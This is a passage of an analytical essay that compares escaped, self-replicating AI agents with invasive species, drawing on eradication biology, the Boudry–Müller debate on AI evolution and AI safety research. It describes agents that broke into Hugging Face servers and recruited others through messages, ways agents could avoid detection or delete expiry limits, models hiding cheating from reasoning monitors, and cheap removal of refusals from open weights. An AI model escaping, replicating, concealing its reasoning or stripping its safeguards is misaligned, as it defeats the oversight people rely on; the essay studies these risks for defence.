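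*Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* uses the pattern of sightings over time instead of estimating detectability. If people saw a species six times in ten months and then not at all for five, it has probably gone. If the species were still present and as easy to see as before, there would be only a 9 per cent chance that all six sightings fell in the first ten of the fifteen months, since (10/15)⁶ ≈ 0.09. The method works poorly for an agent that can hide, because an agent that became more careful after the tenth month would leave the same record as one that had been removed.

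### What is hard for an agent to hide

Unlike a snake in a forest, an agent uses resources that people measure. It has to run on a computer, and the computer's owner pays for the electricity. Renting a computer requires an account, and the provider keeps records of it. Moving a model to another computer uses bandwidth, and most servers log who connected and what they ran.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who commented on Palisade's experiments in Futurism, thinks the traffic would give agents away, because an agent would send 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it took over another machine.

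This argument is good for large models but weaker for small ones. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in its usual form and about 4 gigabytes when compressed, roughly the size of a high-definition film. Agents that use a hosted model create almost no such traffic. Small models can also run on household devices, where there is usually no security team monitoring the traffic. For now, smaller models are worse at replicating, so agents that run on them are easier to miss but also less likely to spread.

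Traces also help only if someone looks at them in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a long trail of messages, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only about a week after the attack had wound down.

The more agents there are, the harder it is for all of them to stay hidden. If a search has a 3 per cent chance of finding any particular agent, and each agent's chance of being found is independent of the others', the search has a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one of five agents and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of a hundred. A long period without a sighting is therefore better evidence against a fast-growing population than against a few agents that have stopped copying themselves.

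Finding one agent can also lead to others. A dead snake reveals little about where the rest are, but agents with the same weights and software share files that a program can search for on every machine. Their messages and accounts may lead to more. Hunters use a similar method with goats, releasing a captured goat with a radio collar so that it leads them to the last herds. Bomford and O'Brien note that this method fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable. It would also work less well on agents that didn't communicate.

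A matching weights file does not prove that a machine hosts an escaped agent, because many people have downloaded Qwen models for ordinary reasons. Investigators would need something more specific, such as the agent's instructions or the address it contacts. Agents can also set up other agents that run on a different model, in which case the weights file would not match.

METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small hidden deployment but would probably struggle to keep it going against a serious effort to remove it.

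### Stored weights as a seed bank

Weeds are often harder to eradicate than animals because they leave seeds in the soil, which botanists call a seed bank. According to EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a summary from Europe's plant protection organisation, an eradication is complete only when no living plants or viable seeds are left. Some seeds from a bottle that the botanist William Beal buried in Michigan in 1879 germinated after researchers dug it up in 2021.

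Seeds are one reason the campaign against witchweed, a parasite of maize, has taken so long. In 45 years, at a cost of more than $250 million, the campaign reduced the infested area in North and South Carolina from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, but witchweed could still spread again from the remaining area.

A stored weights file is inactive until it is run, like a dormant seed. Defenders could shut down every active agent and still leave thousands of files from which someone could start new ones. The developer of an open-weight model can remove it from a website but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

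Weights differ from seeds in ways that mostly make eradication harder. Managers can eradicate a weed by killing every plant before it sets seed, as long as they keep going for longer than the seeds already in the soil last. If half of those seeds died each year, about one in a million would be left after twenty years. Weights files don't stop working with age, and people copy them for legitimate reasons, so waiting won't exhaust the supply.

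A seed can germinate by itself, while a weights file needs someone or something to run it, with software and instructions that turn the model into an agent with an aim. An old model may also find fewer machines to run on, because owners will have fixed the security flaws it knew about. This protection is only partial, because an agent can read about new flaws and its user can give it newer tools.

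Preventing new arrivals is the most important condition for eradicating weeds, according to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*. Bomford and O'Brien similarly thought that feral cats probably could not be eradicated in any region where people keep cats as pets. Nobody can prevent new arrivals of agents built on open-weight models. Even if every escaped agent disappeared tomorrow, someone could release another the next day, deliberately or by accident.

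The condition is easier to meet for agents that depend on a guarded model. If nobody has stolen the weights, the developer can stop new arrivals by closing accounts or withdrawing the model. After a single theft, though, that model could also become part of the seed bank.

### Is it still worth acting early?

The benefit of eradicating agents early does not last if new ones keep arriving. The usual argument for early action is that people pay once, while the population is small, and are then free of it forever. But Bomford and O'Brien cite a count of 27 successful insect eradications in California, 15 of which were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

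It isn't even clear that speed in itself helps against invasive species. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a comparison of 136 campaigns against 75 kinds of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Pyšek, Bacher and colleagues (2012) found in these data that reaction time was unrelated to success. They still recommend acting very early, while infestations are small. This advice can fit the finding because a slow-growing weed may still be confined to one field after ten years, while a fast-growing one may have covered a county in that time.

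If agents multiply as fast as the estimates suggest, a small population could grow large within a few days and become harder to eradicate. Delay would therefore be more dangerous with agents than with most weeds.

Whether repeated early removal is worth the cost depends on how often new groups of agents arrive. For example, removing a group while it is small might cost $50,000, and tolerating an established population might cost $5 million a year. With four arrivals a year, removing every group would cost $200,000, a small fraction of the cost of tolerating the population. With two hundred arrivals a year, it would cost $10 million, twice as much as tolerating the population. Defenders would then do better to spend more on securing machines, so that fewer groups could find machines to run on.

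Eradication can also be useful without being complete and permanent. A hospital can remove every agent from its own network and watch for new ones, as officials on Guam did with their fenced forest. The hospital's defenses may leak, as that fence did, so it can plan to keep searching even after a search finds nothing.

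## Does it matter that humans made the invader?

The brown tree snake evolved in Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands, and Guam's forest birds had never encountered a tree-climbing snake before it arrived. AI agents share much more history with people, who design the models that agents run on, train them on human writing and decide which versions to keep.

This shared history could help either people or the agent. Developers can study a model before releasing it and try to build limits into it. But an agent that escapes already has a lot of information about how people behave and how their computers work.

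### Where is an agent native?

A species' native range is the area where it evolved or arrived without human help. Biologists use it to work out which climates a species tolerates and which enemies it has left behind. An agent has no clear native range. A model trained in Iowa isn't adapted to Iowa, and it would run just as well on the same processors in Finland. Its native surroundings might be the web pages and code it learned from, but those describe the same internet it would spread through.

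An AI agent escapes from human control rather than from a native region. The closest biological cases are feral animals, which descend from animals bred by humans but reproduce outside human control. Feral goats, pigs and cats have done great damage on islands, so a species bred by humans can still become invasive.

Feral animals can still keep traits that people bred into them. A reader commenting on Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a 2026 essay about the evolution of AI, observes that feral dogs are more likely to lick people than to bite them. By the same reasoning, agents built on a docile model might stay fairly docile after escaping. Whether that would last depends on which agents leave the most copies, and researchers have argued about this since 2023.

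### Does competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will shape AI even if no system ever escapes. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Web browsers meet all three, although no browser reproduces by itself. Chrome spread because people preferred it, its rivals copied its features, and Internet Explorer died out.

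Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so the company that uses it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Selection could also work quickly, because many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

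In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many obedient dogs because breeders killed aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this test, since developers choose which ones to build on and release.

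Their criticism exposes a gap in Hendrycks' argument. His definition of natural selection includes breeding, but his biological examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill other males' cubs, come from species that nobody breeds. His example of the law-breaking AI is harder to dismiss, because the breeder is a company that wants profit and doesn't look closely at how the AI earns it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made dangerous technology safer. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers have a reason to avoid an unsafe airline because they would be on the plane. An AI that commits fraud may harm people who have no connection with its seller or its user. Competition protects them only if regulators or courts make the seller pay.

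Domesticated AI can also be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a military could breed systems to kill. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were also domesticated, since OpenAI had started every one of them. Controlling reproduction makes selfishness less likely to evolve over many generations, but it does not guarantee that the current generation will behave.

### Breeders and ecosystems

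The April 2026 PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry makes nearly the same distinction between breeder scenarios, where people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where they don't. Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs like those in Rainey's argument, is an ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them. Researchers have kept such programs isolated from other computers.

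The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI development has come to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is gradually getting closer to one. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents produce descendants. He is right that this is still breeding, although the agents write the changes themselves.

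They also disagree about whether breeders can stay in control. According to a figure caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal and plant breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the organisms, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode their control over AI. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess is weak evidence about agents, because an agent can run commands on a computer and a chess program can only choose moves.

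The caption understates what breeders have done, because they have also selected for controllability. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that some pups were eager for human contact by the sixth generation. AI developers have a harder task because they want both tameness and ability. An agent that can rent a server and install software without help is more useful to its owner, but it would need the same skills to replicate.

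Open-weight models have thousands of breeders, because anyone who downloads one can modify it. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry compares it with the history of dogs and crops, which countless people bred for different traits. He argues that this variety makes a general trend towards selfish AI less likely. That may be true of the average model, but a single lineage is enough for an invasion, so one careless or malicious breeder could cause an invasion even if all the others bred for obedience.

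### The exchange in July

Boudry first made his case in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026). In July, PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary, together with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog. Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

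Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but rare failures matter more in software because every copy of a model has the same flaw, while a dog that bites after passing every test is only one dog. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily.

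Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle often ignore the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames it for air pollution deaths in countries that rejected nuclear power. This disagreement has little practical effect for self-replicating agents, because both sides want to ban their release. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone wants them to, but he doubts that this would end civilisation.

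Neither side says how to tell when a particular system has moved from breeding to evolving on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- It can start new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, code or other parts persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes those parts, such as retraining or self-modification.
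- Some versions do better than others under some pressure, such as a benchmark or the need to avoid removal.
- It has access to an environment such as a web browser or cloud servers.

In Anthropic's experiment, the model that improved by reading its predecessors' notes had the second and third properties. It probably lacked the fourth, since selection seems to have played no part in its improvement. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to release no system that can obtain cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, which reprints the April paper's abstract, lists similar proposals, including controls on replication.

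### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Müller and colleagues' most important claim for defenders is that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour systems that can escape it. They compare this with resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI hard to eradicate.

Resistance can evolve very quickly. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Michael Baym and colleagues let bacteria spread across a giant dish with increasing doses of an antibiotic. Within about ten days, some survived a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. Their enormous numbers helped. If one cell in 100 million resists a drug by chance, a colony of 10 billion contains about a hundred resistant cells before anyone applies the drug.

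Weed populations are smaller and usually produce only one generation a year. Farmers began using the herbicide glyphosate in 1974, and scientists first confirmed a resistant weed, a ryegrass in Australia, in 1996.

A population of agents might be too small and too uniform to evolve ways of evading removal. Checksums prevent copying errors in the weights, and Boudry and Friederich describe most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they copy themselves without any source of variation. Agents can still differ in their notes, settings and software, or run on different models, so selection could still act on them. No one knows how much those differences would help them evade removal.

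To see how strong a control needs to be, suppose a thousand agents have escaped and each adds m others on average before defenders stop it. If m is below 1, the population dies out after adding 1,000 × m/(1 − m) agents in total. Suppose also that each new agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing in a way that lets it evade the defenders.

| Agents each one adds (m) | New agents in total | Chance that at least one can evade |
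| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 111 | 1% |

None of these controls is perfect, but the strongest nearly always works because it leaves too few copies for a rare variant to appear. If m is above 1, the population keeps growing, and a variant that evades the control will almost certainly appear eventually. A control that only slows growth is therefore the most likely to cause the problem that Müller and colleagues describe.

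Vaccines are also imperfect, yet resistance to them is much rarer than resistance to drugs. David Kennedy and Andrew Read proposed two reasons in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (2017). Vaccines usually act before a germ has multiplied inside a person, and they prompt the immune system to attack it in several ways at once. Both reasons apply to agents, so securing machines in advance with several unrelated defences leaves fewer opportunities for agents that can evade them to appear than hunting agents that are already running.

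The calculation is too optimistic if some of the thousand agents can already evade the defenders, because removing the others would leave the evaders with less competition for machines. The calculation also assumes that variants appear by chance, but agents can look for a way round a control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might predict what it needs in order to survive and then find the code for it. This would take planning rather than a large population or many generations, so we can learn little about it from antibiotic resistance.

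Some experimental evidence from AI development supports this claim. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training adjusts one model repeatedly rather than selecting among many models, but the result is what Müller and colleagues would predict.

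One method farmers use against insecticide resistance would not work on agents. Farmers who grow maize that produces its own insecticide often plant some ordinary maize nearby, so that susceptible insects survive and mate with the few resistant ones. Most of the offspring are then susceptible if resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the gene to be resistant. Agents don't mate, so leaving some of the easily caught ones alone would not dilute the traits that help others evade capture.

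### What makers can look for and build in

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI models are largely opaque to the people who make them, but access to the weights still helps. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. Finding a goal that colleagues had planted does not show that developers would find one that arose by accident, but biologists never had a comparable way to examine a snake's intentions.

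People other than its makers can also examine an open-weight model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that, in 13 open-weight chat models, refusals of harmful requests depended on one pattern of internal activity. Removing the pattern from the weights largely stopped the refusals, so what makers learn about how a limit works can help someone else remove it.

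Geneticists have thought about limits that an organism can't easily lose. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that gets into more than half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does harm. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) proposes a drive that eventually stops. The drive consists of a chain of parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it gradually disappears, and then the later parts fail one after another.

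A developer could give an agent an expiry date, as the creator of the Code Red worm did. The date would stop unaltered agents, but not one that found and deleted the line of code enforcing it, because the agent would work just as well without that line.

Limits last longer if losing them harms the organism. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex* (2018), Kyros Kyrou and colleagues aimed a gene drive at a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Mutations that would block the drive also tend to disrupt the gene. The drive eliminated two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and no effective resistance appeared.

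Nobody has shown how to tie a model's refusals to its abilities in this way. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of a model's refusals for less than $200 while largely preserving its general performance. For now, keeping the weights on the developer's own servers is the limit that is hardest to remove. An agent that relies on a hosted model can delete an expiry date, but it can't keep running without the model.

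### Using AI against escaped agents

Boudry expects people to need docile, domesticated AI to hunt down the feral kind. Releasing one species to control another, which biologists call biological control, has gone badly wrong several times. In 1977 officials brought the rosy wolfsnail to Moorea, in French Polynesia, to eat the giant African snail. The wolfsnail ate the island's native tree snails instead, and nearly all of them were gone from the wild within about ten years.

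Biologists now carefully test what a new control species will attack. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014), Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 species released against weeds and found no known serious side effects for more than 99 per cent of them. Developers could test defensive AI too, but the results would be less reliable if its behaviour changed with its instructions or what it read.

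The Welchia worm was an attempt at a self-spreading defender. In August 2003 it broke into Windows computers, deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004, but its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic. In September 2003 it disrupted the computer system that the US State Department used to check visa applicants.

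Most of this danger disappears if the defender can't copy itself and works only on machines whose owners have agreed to it. Such a defender is more like a guard dog than a released predator. It can still go wrong, as in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Defensive AI might also be recruited by the agents it is meant to stop, a risk that doesn't arise with control species such as the ladybirds used against aphids. The agents at Hugging Face recruited hundreds of others by leaving them messages. A defensive agent that read those messages while investigating might have joined too, especially if it ran on the same model. Defenders could reduce this risk by using a different model and letting the agent report what it finds but not act on it.

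### An invader that people want

Many invasive plants spread because people like them. *The changing role of ornamental horticulture in alien plant invasions* (van Kleunen, Essl and colleagues, 2018) found that at least 75 per cent of the plant species established outside their native range grow in domestic gardens somewhere. Nurseries also promote traits that help plants invade, such as fast growth.

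The longer nurseries sell a foreign plant, the more likely it is to establish itself in the wild. Robert Pemberton and Hong Liu showed this in *Marketing time predicts naturalization of horticultural plants* (2009), using the old catalogues of a Florida nursery. Of the 1,903 foreign species the nursery had sold, 15 per cent later established themselves in the state, compared with about 70 per cent of those sold for thirty years or more. Longer sales put more plants in more gardens, so this is another effect of propagule pressure.

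The same cause exists for AI models. A popular open-weight model runs on many machines, under many people's instructions, so it has more chances to escape than one that few people use. Customers also pay for agents that can fix their own errors and keep working overnight, and both abilities would help an escaped agent. The parallel is weaker for hosted models, because one company keeps the weights no matter how many people use them.

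People may defend an invader after it has spread. In 1997 Italian authorities began removing grey squirrels, which threatened the native red squirrel, from a site in Piedmont. Animal-rights groups took the officials to court. By the time the courts acquitted the officials in 2000, eradication was no longer practical, according to Sandro Bertolino and Piero Genovesi's *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel in Italy* (2003).

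Some people are already attached to particular AI models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users wanted a company to keep running a product, which is very different from sheltering an escaped agent. But an escaped agent would need only a few people willing to host it. Someone who thought of it as a friend might keep a copy of its files and restart it after a clean-up.

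Müller and colleagues ask who was in control when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry finds it misleading to call such products selfish, because people chose the traits and the harm comes from familiar human motives. Whether we describe people as in control or as manipulated makes no difference to how far the plant spreads, just as a gardener's watering helps a foreign vine equally in either case.

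### Unprepared natives and missing enemies

Introduced predators often do unusual damage because their prey don't recognise the danger. In *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations* (2007), Pälvi Salo and colleagues combined the results of field experiments and found that introduced predators had about twice the effect of native ones. Prey can adapt, but usually over generations. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that after cane toads reached Australia, red-bellied black snakes became more resistant to the toads' poison and less inclined to eat them in fewer than 23 generations.

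People can learn about a new danger in an afternoon, and they have been reading stories about rogue machines for a century. The finding still applies to targets that can't learn, such as a TV box whose maker no longer issues updates. It also applies for a while to people facing an unfamiliar trick. An office worker may know that AI can imitate voices and still believe a faked call from her manager.

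An agent has much more information about its new environment than most invaders do. A snake that reaches a new island has no information about the birds there, whereas an agent's model was trained on manuals for the software it will encounter, reports of past break-ins and many examples of how people write to colleagues. Biologists who study unprepared natives usually assume that both sides are new to each other, so their findings may understate how quickly an agent could take advantage of people.

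Another common explanation for invasions is that the invader has left its enemies behind. In *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (2003), Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 plant species in their native Europe and in the United States, where they had become established. On average, 84 per cent fewer fungi and 24 per cent fewer viruses infected each species in its new range. A plant gains from this only if those diseases were holding it back at home.

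An agent with its own copy of the weights also leaves some enemies behind. On the developer's servers, other software may screen its requests, staff may read its logs, and someone can switch it off. These controls aren't copied along with the weights. An agent that uses a hosted model escapes much less of this control, because its provider can still monitor it and cut off its access.

An agent gains more by leaving if its developer was watching it closely. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so those agents had few active enemies to escape. They would also have met new enemies outside. A plant that crosses an ocean may find few diseases that can infect it, but other people's networks already had security software, spam filters and fraud checks before the first AI agent existed.
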